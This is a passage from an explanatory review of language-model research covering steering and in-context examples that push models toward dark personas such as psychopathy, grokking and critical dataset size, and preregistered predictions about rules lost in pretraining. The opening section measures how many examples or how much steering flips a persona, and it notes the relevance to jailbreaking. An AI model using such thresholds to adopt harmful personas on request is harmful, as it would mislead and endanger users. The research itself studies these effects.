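The researchers found the expected S-shaped response to steering between magnitudes of −3 and 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilistic personas. With much stronger steering, the probability of the persona's answer moved towards 50%, even in prompts with many examples. Under the formula, the probability should approach 0 or 100% as the steering magnitude m grows in either direction.

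Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) offer an explanation in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. Language models rescale their activations before producing an output. They prove that as the steering vector grows, it comes to dominate the rescaled activations, until the output no longer depends on the prompt. If the model gives the same probability of Yes to every question, and Yes is the persona's answer to half of them, the average probability of the persona's answer is exactly 50%. A limit on the magnitude is therefore reasonable, but Bigelow and colleagues found that its position differs between personas, so anyone who applies the formula to a new persona must also measure the limit.

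Steering had no clear effect on one further model, phi-4-mini-instruct. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that this model may represent the persona in a way a single direction doesn't capture, or that their method produced a poor vector. The high correlations come from models on which steering worked, so they don't show how often it would work on a model chosen for other reasons.

### Averages and single prompts

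The formula describes averages over 100 prompts, and Bigelow and colleagues say that it fits these averages better than it fits the raw data. An average can have a threshold that no single prompt has. If half the prompts switch abruptly after 4 examples and the other half after 64, the average is 50% from 4 to 64. A developer worried about jailbreaking would care most about the prompts that switch after 4 examples.

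Averaging also makes curves smoother. *EdgeBench* (2026) fitted S-shaped curves to the progress of AI agents learning from long interaction with an environment. Progress on single tasks was noisy, but the error of the fit fell steadily as the researchers averaged over more tasks, from one to all 134. Averaging may also create a curve's shape. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) mentions earlier suggestions that a power law can arise from averaging individuals who each follow an exponential. To check this in their own data, the researchers fitted each individual separately and predicted the last observation. The power law had the smallest error in more cases than the alternatives did. The same check on single sequences of persona examples would show whether the exponent 1 − α describes how a model learns from one prompt or partly results from averaging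 over different prompts.

There is a theoretical reason to expect such a mixture. In the simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse, a concept's probability follows an S-shaped curve as steering increases, but its position and stretch depend on the prompt. The constant a would then summarise many different responses to steering.

### Other curves that fit as well

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) had already compared four formulas for the effect of examples alone. One was also based on Bayes' rule, but its evidence grows in proportion to N, without the exponent 1 − α. The others were two power laws and a logistic curve in the logarithm of N. On small models trained on artificial data, all four fitted the complete curves almost equally well, with errors between 2.7% and 2.8% of the average probability. The researchers then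 fitted each formula to only the first 5% of the points and used it to predict the rest. The errors ranged from 4.9% for the Bayesian formula to 11.4% for one of the power laws.

For seven publicly available models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues compared the formulas only by how well they fitted the complete data. These data included three persona sets from the collection that Bigelow and colleagues used. Most differences between the formulas were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is compatible with Bayesian updating, but that they had not shown models to be Bayesian, since other formulas fitted equally well.

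Their logistic curve is a useful alternative to the crossover formula. Suppose the log odds are 2·ln(N/16) + m, which gives the same unsteered threshold of 16 and the same steepness there as the first set of invented constants. The crossover is then 16·e^(−m/2), which is 9.7 examples at m = 1 and 26 at m = −1, compared with 9 and 25 from the original formula. At m = −3, the logistic curve gives 72 and the original formula gives 49. Interpolating between small steering magnitudes would not distinguish the two, but a few precise crossover measurements under strong negative steering would.

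Simpler formulas can describe the response to steering as well. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports, also for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that straight lines describe the response to steering towards moral values such as care and fairness, with R² above 0.97 for three of the five values. This doesn't contradict Bigelow and colleagues, because a short stretch of an S-shaped curve looks straight, but it shows that the S shape matters only over a wide enough range of magnitudes. The choice of S-shaped curve can also affect an estimated threshold. In the preprint *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) measured how far the midpoint of the steering response moved when a model worked as a tool-using agent instead of in an ordinary chat. Switching between five S-shaped formulas changed the estimated size of this shift by a factor of up to 2.99, but not its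 direction.

### Later extensions

Two later preprints build on the formula, but neither repeats the persona experiment with constants fixed in advance. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) applied the in-context part of the formula to Llama-3.1-8B. Their prompts list words in the order of a random walk through a hidden network, either a 4 × 4 grid or a ring of 16 words, and the model has to predict a neighbour of the current word. They refitted the constants and added a rule that b should be lower for more complex networks. The grid, which takes more bits to describe, did have the lower b. But the rule has two constants and the experiment has only two networks, so the rule can fit any pair of values exactly. The result shows that b differs between the networks, and complexity is one possible reason. Using the first two networks to predict b for a third, then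 comparing the prediction with the fitted value, would test the rule.

In *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), Li, Wu and colleagues examined the steering term using models that read records of coin tosses and predict the next one. When the researchers added a vector only once, at the end of a record, sixteen further tosses removed most of its effect in two 8-billion-parameter models. Llama-3.1-8B kept at most 12% of the vector's effect, compared with 42% of the effect of ordinary tosses. The vector's effect survived an unrelated passage of the same length, so the new evidence had removed it. In Qwen3.8-27B, the vector's effect lasted at least as well as that of ordinary tosses. The crossover formula treats steering as a constant a·m that further evidence does not reduce, which suits a vector applied the whole time the model reads the examples but not one added once.

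Li and colleagues also found that the number of observations does not determine their effect. Llama-3.1-8B's prediction responded to sixteen new tosses on a separate line but not to the same tosses at the end of the existing line. Persona prompts avoid most of this variation because every example has the same format, so N can stand for the amount of evidence. According to *Stories in Space* (2026), the amount of evidence in ordinary text varies so much between passages that in-context learning is harder to model directly. A formula for such text would need to replace N with a measure of the evidence each passage contributes.

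## Critical dataset size in grokking

Grokking is delayed generalisation, in which a network learns to answer every example in its training data but begins to answer unseen examples correctly only later, sometimes after thousands more training steps. Power and colleagues first described it in 2021, in small networks learning arithmetic and similar tasks. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposed an explanation that implied a threshold called the critical dataset size. The formulas for induction heads and steering gave numbers for behaviours that researchers had already observed. This theory gave no number, but it led the team to two behaviours that, to their knowledge, nobody had reported.

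Their main task was addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. After 112 comes 0, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113² = 12,769 possible sums. The researchers train a one-layer transformer (a small version of the network type behind most language models) on some of the sums and test it on the rest. Memorising the training sums does not help with the others, but by the end of grokking the network has learned a general method, which Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023. To add a and b, the network represents each number as an angle on several circles and adds the angles. It then scores each candidate answer c by summing cos(ω(a + b − c)) over a few frequencies ω. Every cosine equals 1 for the right answer, and some are almost always lower for a wrong one.

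### Why more data should favour the general rule

Weight decay is a penalty on large weights that the training process minimises together with the prediction error:

loss = prediction error + (α/2) × (norm of the weights)²

The norm is the square root of the sum of all squared weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The prediction error keeps falling as the network assigns higher probability to correct answers. This requires larger logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities, and larger logits usually require larger weights. The penalty favors smaller weights, so training settles where the two effects balance.

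Varma and colleagues use "circuit" loosely, for any internal mechanism that turns inputs into logits. An efficient circuit produces large logits with a small parameter norm. If a network contains a memorising and a generalising circuit, and both fit all the training examples, weight decay favours the more efficient one. Grokking follows if the generalising circuit is more efficient but develops more slowly. They tested this in a simulation that replaced the learned circuits with two fixed lookup tables, and it reproduced grokking under these conditions. Test error stayed high when they made the generalising table less efficient than the memorising one, and the delay before generalisation vanished when both tables gained strength equally fast.

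A generalising circuit already answers each new example correctly, so it can keep the same weights and its efficiency stays constant as the dataset grows. A memorising circuit has to store nearly every new example, which takes additional norm, so its efficiency falls. Varma and colleagues assumed that memorising is more efficient when there are only a few examples. The two circuits should therefore be equally efficient at some larger size, called the critical dataset size.

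Suppose, with invented figures, that a generalising circuit needs a squared norm of 2,500 to reach a certain logit, and a memorising circuit needs 2.5 per example. The critical size is then 1,000 examples, where both circuits need the same squared norm. Memorising is more efficient with 500 examples, when it needs 1,250, but less efficient with 2,000, when it needs 5,000. Doubling α doubles the penalty for both circuits, so the critical size stays the same. If the network happens to find a generalising circuit that needs a 10% larger squared norm, 2,750, the critical size rises to 1,100. The theory doesn't supply any of these figures or imply that the squared norm needed for memorising grows linearly with the number of examples. Varma and colleagues also note that a task with few possible inputs may never reach the critical size.

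### Four predictions and their tests

The first prediction was the premise itself, that memorising becomes less efficient with more data and generalising does not. Testing it required networks with only one kind of circuit. To get memorising networks, the researchers trained on sums with random answers, which no rule can produce. To get generalising networks, they trained on large datasets and checked that the cosine method accounted for more than 95% of the norm of the logits. At a fixed logit, the norm of the memorising networks rose with dataset size, while that of the generalising networks stayed flat. However, results varied widely between seeds, and the most efficient memorising networks had a lower norm than the generalising ones.

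The second prediction was that a network that had learned the rule from all 12,769 sums would lose it if training continued on a subset below the critical size. Memorising is more efficient than the rule at that size, so the network should switch to memorising even though no example contradicts the rule. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. Unlike the loss of a rule during ordinary pretraining, it follows a deliberate cut in the data. As predicted, test accuracy fell from near 100% to near zero as the subset shrank, and it also fell in many of nine further tasks.

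Networks often lose old abilities when they train on new data, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, so the collapse alone would be modest evidence for the theory. The third prediction is more distinctive. If the critical size doesn't depend on α, the final accuracy should be the same for weak and strong weight decay, whereas if weight decay erased knowledge, stronger decay should erase more. In modular addition, the accuracy curves for different strengths almost coincided, and in most of the other tasks the drop also came at the same dataset size.

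The fourth prediction was closer to a possibility, because the theory doesn't determine whether training near the critical size would select one circuit or keep a mixture of both. A mixture would produce a delayed rise to middling accuracy, which the researchers call semi-grokking. They trained 10 seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050, slightly above their estimate of the typical critical size, and hoped that chance would produce evenly matched circuits in a few runs. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly showed semi-grokking at the end of training.

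Six runs are enough to show that the state can occur, but they are weaker evidence about its cause. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs (passes through the training data) and then generalised fully. One run with 1,532 examples stayed near 55% for 10 million epochs before it reached 100%. Varma and colleagues guess that many of the semi-grokking runs would also have generalised fully with more training. Partial generalisation can have other causes as well. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) reports that the choice of training examples can limit the accuracy a network reaches through grokking.

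The theory predicted that a critical size exists, that a trained network loses the rule below it, and that the strength of weight decay doesn't shift it. It did not predict what that size is, and it allowed semi-grokking without requiring it. Varma and colleagues also predicted a sharp transition but did not say how wide it would be, and a mixture of circuits would make the change more gradual. In their appendix, the final accuracy after ungrokking rises smoothly with dataset size.

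No reports of ungrokking had been published before the paper predicted it, so nobody could have adjusted the theory to fit them. But predicting that accuracy will collapse at some dataset size rules out far less than predicting that it will fall to 50% at 900 examples, give or take 100. The efficiency experiment could have supplied such a number, since the critical size is where the curves for memorising and generalising cross. The paper uses those curves only to confirm their directions. It also gives no dated record of the predictions, and says that early measurements of the two circuits helped the researchers form their theory.

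### Two values for one threshold

In the experiments, the starting point affected the outcome, which should not happen if efficiency alone decides which circuit a network ends up with. Networks that started with the general rule ended with an accuracy near 0.7 after further training on about 800 to 1,000 examples, while a network trained from scratch ended near 0.7 with about 2,000.

Part of this gap probably comes from selection, because the from-scratch experiment was a search for unusual runs. The run with 1,532 examples that eventually reached 100% shows how much seeds differ. But training from scratch also seems to have missed the best available solution. When the researchers trained on the same small datasets from both starting points, the networks that began with the rule always ended with a lower training loss. Training on all the sums may help a network find an efficient generalising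 circuit that it would rarely find with only 2,000 of them. Training time also matters, because the wait for grokking grows faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks.

Varma and colleagues concluded that the critical dataset size is an oversimplified concept, because initialisation and training dynamics affect which circuits a network finds. The argument about efficiency still holds, but the threshold depends on the particular run as well as the task.

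### Grokking without weight decay

Researchers had already seen grokking in networks trained without weight decay, although it was slower and often much harder to produce. Varma and colleagues called this the biggest limitation of their explanation, which they accepted was incomplete. They said that some other effect, such as a bias in gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts the weights), probably also favours generalising circuits. If the speed of the transition depends on the sum of this effect and that of weight decay, grokking should become slower as weight decay falls, but not disappear.

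The reply is plausible, but it came after the observation it explains, and it doesn't establish how strong the second effect is. It also weakens the third prediction, because the critical size could change at very low weight decay if the second effect ranks circuits by something other than norm. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) supports the objection with a mathematical model in which delayed generalisation can persist without weight decay. In this model, regularisation (the general name for penalties such as weight decay) determines whether a given level of test performance is reachable.

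### Forecasting the delay

How much weight decay contributes is easier to judge with a formula for the delay. In the preprint *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) assume that weight decay shrinks the squared norm V exponentially after memorisation, and that generalisation comes when V reaches a critical value V*:

delay = ln(V_mem / V*) / (2κηλ)

Here V_mem is the squared norm at memorisation, η the learning rate (the size of each training step), λ the strength of weight decay, and κ a correction for the training algorithm. The researchers estimated κ = 0.252 and V* = 2,501 from ten runs with a modulus of 97, η = 0.001 and λ = 1. V_mem was about 11,900 in these runs, which gives a delay of about 3,100 steps, close to the observed 2,800. A real test of the formula requires other settings, where a researcher can calculate the delay as soon as the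 network has memorised its data.

On 26 runs with other learning rates or weight decays, the average error was 17.7%, while the delays varied 41-fold. This is lower than the 34.6% that the same group reported for an earlier method in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026). Grokking times in the original setting varied by about 20% between runs, so there was little room to do better. The test is stricter than the published correlation for induction heads because both constants came from other runs. But much of the 41-fold range comes from dividing by η and λ, which the researcher chooses. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) derives the same inverse dependence for simplified linear models and finds it in modular addition too. A fair baseline would be a rule that uses η and λ but ignores the norm.

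The formula was less accurate when the task changed. Truong and colleagues report an average error of 23.3% over all 46 test runs, but that includes 26 easier runs. The average error for the 12 runs with a new modulus, calculated from the published averages, was about 38%, and for a modulus of 53 it was 67%. A test on a second type of network gave errors close to the original 17.7%, but four of the ten calibration runs had already used that type.

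An intervention raises doubts about whether the norm causes the delay. The researchers shrank every weight by 10% at the moment of memorisation, which reduced V by 19%. According to the formula, this should shorten the delay by about 420 steps. Over three pairs of runs, the delay grew by a median of 80 steps, with a 95% interval from 353 steps shorter to 419 longer. Three pairs are very few, but the interval narrowly excludes the formula's value. Truong and colleagues suggest that the weights also have to change direction, which doesn't happen when they are shrunk uniformly. This fits the account of Varma and colleagues, in which norm has to move from one circuit to the other.

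The same preprint also tested grokking without weight decay. When the researchers switched weight decay off at memorisation, none of three networks generalised within 30,000 steps, about ten times the usual wait. With weight decay at λ = 0.01 from the start, there was no grokking within 50,000 steps. The formula gives a delay of about 310,000 steps for that setting, so this doesn't rule out grokking later. It does limit the size of the second effect that Varma and colleagues proposed. If that effect acted like additional weight decay, more than about 0.05 of it would have brought the delay under 50,000 steps, so in this setting it was at most about a twentieth as strong as the standard weight decay of 1.

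None of these were registered predictions. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) comes closer in one respect, because its authors defined a timing measure on 15 seeds before training another 15 to test it. In the new runs, the measured event again came after grokking, by 560 to 1,140 steps (95% interval). This confirms the order of events, but the event can't be used to forecast grokking because it happens afterward.

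### Forecasting the amount of data

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated the data threshold in a preprint, *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, using a method from physics for locating phase transitions. They trained networks on modular addition with 13 different moduli, 10 training fractions and 50 seeds per combination, and measured how strongly the activations concentrate in a few directions. Statistics of this measure for different moduli crossed at a training fraction of about 0.39, which is the estimated threshold. A follow-up with closely spaced fractions and moduli up to 397 gave 0.418. If the threshold fraction is the same for all moduli, the critical number of examples grows with the square of the modulus. The fractions can be converted to numbers of examples at a modulus of 113 for comparison with the 2023 results.

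| Measurement | Examples at modulus 113 | Share of all sums |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy near 0.7 after removing data (Varma and colleagues) | 800–1,000 | 6–8% |
| Accuracy near 0.7 from scratch (Varma and colleagues) | about 2,000 | 16% |
| Crossing point, first experiment (Bi and colleagues) | about 5,000 | 39% |
| Crossing point, follow-up (Bi and colleagues) | about 5,300 | 42% |

The networks and measures differ, but training time probably explains much of the gap. Bi and colleagues stopped after 40,000 steps, while some of the 2023 runs lasted more than 30 million. A network that would eventually generalise from 2,000 examples would be counted as a failure if training stopped early, so any forecast of a critical dataset size has to include the training time. For each combination of modulus and fraction, the 50 seeds also used the same training examples, so they don't measure how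 much the threshold depends on which examples are chosen.

Studying the critical dataset size requires multiple seeds. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) found that, in a model with about 12,000 parameters, the share of data needed for grokking depended more on the modulus than on the structure of the task. Three other apparent findings from single runs, including that the graphics processor suppressed grokking, disappeared when the researchers repeated the runs with more seeds.

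More data can also end grokking by slowing memorisation, because a network that learns the rule before it has memorised anything shows no delay. In the preprint *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained models on half of all pairs in modular division. They timed memorisation on random answers and generalisation on the real task, then fitted a formula to each for ten prime moduli from 97 to 139. Memorisation slows steeply as the data fill more of the model's capacity. Extrapolated to larger primes, the formulas imply that above a modulus of about 168 (95% interval 149 to 193), no model of any size would show a delay in all ten seeds.

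Song and Ye then compared this limit with runs on larger primes. Five combinations of model size and prime, at primes 173, 181 and 191, still showed a delay in every seed, but none did at 193, 197 or 199. The extrapolation correctly predicted that consistent grokking would become rarer and stop among the sizes they tried, and the largest prime where it occurred, 191, lies inside the interval. The estimate is less accurate as a dataset size, because the number of training examples grows with the square of the prime. The predicted limit corresponds to about 14,000 examples and the observed one to about 18,000.

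## Registered predictions about which learned rules survive pretraining

None of the grokking forecasts came with a dated record made before the runs that tested it. Juliana Li and Diya Sreedhar kept such a record for related predictions about which rules a small language model still follows at the end of pretraining, its main training on a large body of text. Their June 2026 workshop paper lists 42 predictions and the outcome of each, including the failures.

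Li and Sreedhar's main example is the English rule that the next pronoun after "Sue cried because" should be "she". A model with 11.5 million parameters learned this rule during ordinary training on web text, then lost it. Its accuracy at preferring "she" to "he" on held-out test sentences was 0.94 by step 925 but close to zero by step 3,500. The training text still contained evidence for the rule, and the model's overall prediction error did not reveal the change. Li and Sreedhar call this natural ungrokking. Varma and colleagues predicted ungrokking after a dataset is deliberately cut below a critical size, but here nobody changed the data.

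Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, found that models are less likely to forget frequent tokens than rare ones during pretraining. Li and Sreedhar proposed that frequency also determines whether a model keeps a rule. Their measure, support frequency, is how often the training text contains an example of the rule. For instance, "she" is the first pronoun after a girl's name about 1.7 times per 1,000 tokens in TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories.

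### Scoring the runs

Li and Sreedhar trained the same small architecture on TinyStories and on web text. They used three amounts of data relative to model size and three seeds for each, so the basic grid has 18 runs. Each run lasts 4,400 steps and takes about half an hour on one graphics processor, so repeating the study takes little compute.

Each test item has the start of a sentence and two possible continuations, and the model is right if it gives the correct one a higher probability. When the sentence contains a girl's name, the rule conflicts with a general tendency to write "he", the more common pronoun. Items with boys' names serve as a control, because there the rule and the tendency agree. A model that wrote "she" after every name would do well on the girls' names and badly on the boys'.

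The researchers coded the rules for classifying a run and froze them before reading the results. The code smooths accuracy on the conflicting items over three checkpoints, averages the last tenth of the measurements to get the final value, and then applies the first label that fits.

| Label | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Unstable | Accuracy still varies by 0.2 or more at the end |
| Recovered | Final accuracy is at least 0.8 |
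| Displaced | Accuracy reached 0.8 earlier but ends at 0.6 or below |
| Partial | Accuracy reached 0.8 earlier and ends between 0.6 and 0.8 |
| Never | Accuracy never reached 0.8 |

A run's label counts only if accuracy on the control items ends at 0.8 or higher and less than 0.15 below its peak.

These labels describe the end of a run, so they depend on when training stops. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports that Pythia 160M's accuracy on sentences like the one about Mary and John fell below chance and later recovered, while its average error on ordinary text fell steadily. Wen, Wu and colleagues, in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, report that models switch suddenly throughout pretraining between copying patterns and generalising. Some rules that Li and Sreedhar's models had lost by step 4,400 might have returned with longer training.

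The second measure is the margin, the log probability of "she" minus that of "he" after a girl's name. It is zero when both are equally likely. At a margin of 0.5, "she" is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely as "he". One registered prediction was that the margin would cross zero when the behaviour collapsed. The two events occurred within 100 training steps of each other.

The margin also shows how much accuracy exaggerates the change, since accuracy depends only on which pronoun is more likely. In the three web runs with the most data, "she" was at most about 3 to 7 times as likely as "he", and by the end "he" was 1.3 to 2.1 times as likely as "she". That shift took accuracy from near 100% to near zero. In TinyStories, "she" went from at least 900,000 times as likely as "he" at some point in training to only 11 to 120 times as likely at the end, but accuracy stayed at 100% throughout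 this much larger decline. The web models had therefore learned only a weak version of the rule before they lost it.

### Gates and falsifiers

Two validity checks determine whether a prediction can be scored as a pass or a failure. The first requires a run's margin to have reached at least 0.5 at some point, because a margin that never rose cannot show a collapse. If fewer than two of the three seeds meet this condition, the researchers give no verdict on the margin. The second check applies to experiments that edit the training text. The edit is meant to affect only one rule, so the researchers also test four unrelated rules. If two or more of those rules fail to survive the edit, the researchers discard the whole combination of settings.

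Li and Sreedhar also named a falsifier for seven of their ten groups of predictions, meaning an outcome that would count against the idea behind the group, not just one prediction. A falsifier is useful only if it could realistically occur, and in some cases the gates prevented that.

Li and Sreedhar stored their predictions in a version-control system, recorded later changes as dated amendments, and released the record with the analysis code. They also forbade themselves to add seeds after reading a verdict. The Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes preregistration, describes it as submitting a research plan to a registry. An outside registry gives stronger proof of timing than a researcher's own repository, where the owner can set the dates. But the many failed predictions in the record make it less likely that Li and Sreedhar wrote them after seeing the results.

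### Two corpora and the public models

All four predictions for the grid passed. The pronoun rule survived in all nine TinyStories runs and in none of the nine web runs. The related rule for "herself" and "himself" also ended below 0.8 on web text. Four rules with more support, including the choice between "a" and "an", ended at 0.8 or higher in every web run. The pronoun rule ended no higher with the most web data than with the least.

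The models had clearly lost the pronoun rule by the end of the three web runs with the most data, when they gave 0, 2 and 2 correct answers out of 12. The grid table labels these runs Unstable, but the intervention table labels the unedited web runs Displaced. With only 12 items, a change of three answers is enough to make a run Unstable. The researchers therefore wrote 864 more items for three rules, using new sentence patterns, and registered three predictions about them. All three predictions held, so the result doesn't depend on the wording of the original items.

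The grid cannot show that support frequency causes the difference. The two corpora have different vocabularies, and the researchers used weight decay and twice the main learning rate for TinyStories, but no weight decay for web text. They chose the learning rates in advance for good reasons, but any of these differences might affect whether a model keeps a weak rule.

To see whether larger models also lose the rule, Li and Sreedhar tested public checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and of the one-billion-parameter OLMo. Other people had already trained these models, but Li and Sreedhar registered their predictions before anyone in the study read the relevant results. The rule again appeared and then collapsed, and the depth of the collapse followed model size in the predicted order. A numerical prediction about the depth in the smallest Pythia model missed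 by 0.008, and a prediction about borderline cases also failed.

In each surviving TinyStories run, disabling a single attention head in the last layer removed at least three quarters of the final margin. The head varied across seeds. In the collapsed web runs, no single head produced most of the margin. A simple probe for the gender of the name scored about 0.95 at the end of the TinyStories runs but only 0.56 on web text (chance is 0.5). The web model had therefore mostly stopped passing the name's gender to the position where it predicts the pronoun. Li and Sreedhar planned these analyses after they knew the main results and present them only as description.

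In *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, a more exploratory study of the same kind of model, Li and Sreedhar found that three of eight structural abilities rose and then collapsed in every seed, even though the training text resembled TinyStories. Accuracy at ending a sentence, for example, fell from 74% to 24%. They call this result hypothesis-generating. The critical head again differed between seeds.

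### Removing the evidence

Editing one corpus is a better test of causation because everything else stays the same. In TinyStories, the researchers changed "she" to "he" after girls' names in a chosen share of cases. Each edit turns evidence for the rule into evidence against it without changing the amount of text.

In the unedited stories, "she" follows a girl's name about 7.9 times as often as "he", and the rule survived in all three seeds. Changing 43.7% of the pronouns lowered this ratio to 1.04. At that level, one seed met the standard for survival and none counted as Displaced. With every pronoun changed, all three seeds lost the rule, and the average margin fell from +3.68 to −2.99. The registered prediction that more edits would cause a deeper collapse passed, with the results in exactly the predicted order, though with so few levels of editing this can also happen by chance.

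At a third dose, with 64.5% changed and a ratio of 0.49, the model also lost the rule in all three seeds. But in two of them it no longer chose correctly between "a" and "an", which the edit should not have affected. This voided the result under the second gate, so two predictions that might have passed could not be scored.

Li and Sreedhar repeated the experiment with a second rule, that "an" comes before a vowel sound. The original TinyStories text has 485,862 cases of "an" before a word that begins with a vowel and 20,731 cases of "a", a ratio of 23.4. Changing a share p of the correct cases to "a" gives

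ratio = (1 − p) × 485,862 / (20,731 + p × 485,862)

At p = 0.5, 242,931 correct cases and 263,662 incorrect ones remain, so the ratio of correct to incorrect is 0.92. The researchers trained with three seeds at each of five doses.

| Share of "an" changed | Ratio of evidence for to against | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 23.4 | Rule survives in all three seeds, with accuracy at the ceiling |
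| 50% | 0.92 | Final accuracies of 0.76, 0.69 and 0.55 |
| 66.7% | 0.47 | Rule appears, then collapses |
| 75% | 0.32 | Lower average than at 66.7% |
| 90% | 0.11 | Lower average than at 75% |
| 100% | 0 | Rule never appears, final accuracy 0 in all three seeds |

Three of the five predictions were correct: average accuracy fell at every step, the full edit eliminated the rule, and other rules stayed within 0.05 of their usual accuracy. The fourth prediction was that at least two seeds would still score 0.8 with half the cases changed, but none did. The fifth was that the control items would fail at the highest dose, but accuracy on them stayed at 0.94 or higher in all 18 runs. The failure of the fifth prediction helps the study, because it means that every result in the table is valid.

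Both rules become unreliable when the evidence for and against them is roughly equal. The pronoun rule does so somewhere between ratios of 0.49 and 1.04, and the "an" rule has already weakened at 0.92. The doses are too far apart to locate either threshold precisely.

### Trying to bring the rule back

If a model loses the rule because web text contains too little support for it, adding support should prevent the loss. Li and Sreedhar added sentences in which "she" follows a girl's name and "he" follows a boy's name, and removed an equal amount of neutral text. They tested support at 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 3 times its frequency in TinyStories. They predicted that the two highest levels would restore the rule, but neither did in any seed.

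At a dose of 1, the model answered 11 of the 12 items correctly with one seed, but it failed the control items, so it had become too likely to write "she" in general. The average margin turned positive at this dose, as predicted, but only to +0.16, which makes "she" 17% more likely than "he". At a dose of 3, the margin was negative again.

About a third of the added sentences came after the step at which the rule usually collapsed, so they may have come too late. To test this, the researchers registered an amendment before running a new experiment. They put the whole dose of 1 into the first 2,400 steps in one set of runs and after step 2,800 in another. The early dose failed too, with final accuracies of 0.17, 0.36 and 0.66. The third seed reached 100% while the sentences were being added, but lost the rule afterward. The late dose also failed, as predicted.

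Li and Sreedhar conclude that control over the rule is asymmetric, because an edit can destroy it but adding support cannot restore it. However, the two experiments used different names. The first changed pronouns after the names that appear in the test. The second added sentences with 24 other names, so that a model could not pass by memorising those sentences. To recover the rule, a model therefore had to generalise from the added names to the tested ones. The failure could mean that the rule could not be restored, or that the models learned it only for the added names.

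An experiment with a chess model shows that this second explanation is plausible. For *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, a preprint from November 2026, Marosi and Antal trained a model on games in which no king was ever in check. They then taught it replies to knight checks, which a player cannot block. The probability the model gave to legal replies rose from 0.57 to 0.90 for knight checks, but fell from 0.39 to 0.35 in positions where blocking was the only legal reply.

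Marosi and Antal also found that models can recover a skill quickly. They removed the training signal for replies to check but left the moves in the text. When they restored the signal, the models reached the required level with less than 1% of the data that an untrained model needs, or up to 7.5% counting some preparatory training. They restored all the missing examples, whereas in the web text the more common "he" still competed with the rule, and the added sentences used different names. A closer reversal of the first edit would change "he" to "she" after the tested names in web text, then test the model on girls' names that the researchers had left alone.

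### The scoreboard

The table gives the results for all ten groups of predictions. In the "Falsifier" column, "silent" means that the specified outcome did not occur.

| Group | Passed | Failed | Unscoreable | Falsifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot based on data budget alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | none |
| Grid of two corpora | 4 | 0 | 0 | silent |
| Public models | 2 | 2 | 0 | none |
| Critical-frequency theory | 0 | 2 | 0 | silent |
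| Mechanism | 3 | 1 | 2 | triggered |
| Restoring support | 3 | 3 | 2 | triggered |
| Removing support, pronouns | 3 | 0 | 2 | silent |
| Timing of restoration | 1 | 1 | 2 | silent |
| Removing support, "a" and "an" | 3 | 2 | 0 | none |
| New sentence patterns | 3 | 0 | 0 | silent |
| Total | 22 | 12 | 8 | 2 of 7 triggered |

Of the 34 predictions with a verdict, 22 (65%) passed. One of the 22 predicted a positive margin after restoration, as part of a larger prediction that the behaviour would recover. The behaviour did not recover, so a stricter count would leave out that pass.

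Some of the predictions that passed were also almost certain to pass. If every "an" before a vowel becomes "a", a model has no examples to learn the rule from, so the rule was very unlikely to survive. The prediction that a hundredth of the TinyStories dose would not restore the pronoun rule was similarly safe. The prediction that the collapse would follow model size in public checkpoints was riskier, because the researchers based it on much smaller models.

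The directional predictions did best when they concerned the removal of evidence. Earlier work on frequency had made it likely that less support would weaken a rule, and such a prediction passes whether accuracy falls by 10 points or by 90. Predictions with a numerical limit can fail even when the direction is right. The "an" rule weakened as expected, but the prediction required two seeds to reach 0.8 at the 50% dose, and the best seed scored 0.76. In the restoration experiment, the correlation between dose and margin was 0.70, below the registered minimum of 0.8. The researchers had no tested formula for converting the ratio of evidence into accuracy, which they would have needed to set such limits well.

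Some predictions also got the direction wrong. The failure to restore the rule contradicted both the predicted direction and the predicted size, and it triggered one of the falsifiers. The other triggered falsifier belonged to a prediction about whether the margin would be positive or negative in each combination of settings. The timing experiment's falsifier was not triggered, but only because too few early-dose runs had a valid margin to test it. The evidence that contradicting a rule destroys it is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the rule's support frequency alone determines whether a model keeps it.

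### The critical-frequency theory

Li and Sreedhar had also registered a theory of where the boundary between survival and loss lies. According to this theory, a model keeps a rule if the evidence for it outweighs the evidence for the competing habit. They measured the balance with a support ratio:

support ratio = (cases that support the rule + 1) / (cases that support the habit + 1)

Adding 1 to both counts avoids division by zero. For the gender rules, a counting program looked for the first "she" or "he" within 16 tokens of a gendered word or name. For the other rules, it counted particular pairs of adjacent tokens. The researchers fixed this procedure and their predictions before looking at any counts.

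The theory predicted only rankings, not a critical value. It predicted that, among the rules with valid controls in each web setting, those with higher support ratios would end with higher accuracy. It also predicted that the gender rules, which the models lost, would have the lowest ratios. Both predictions failed. The rank correlation between support ratio and accuracy was +0.8 in the setting with the most data, but −0.5 in each of the other two.

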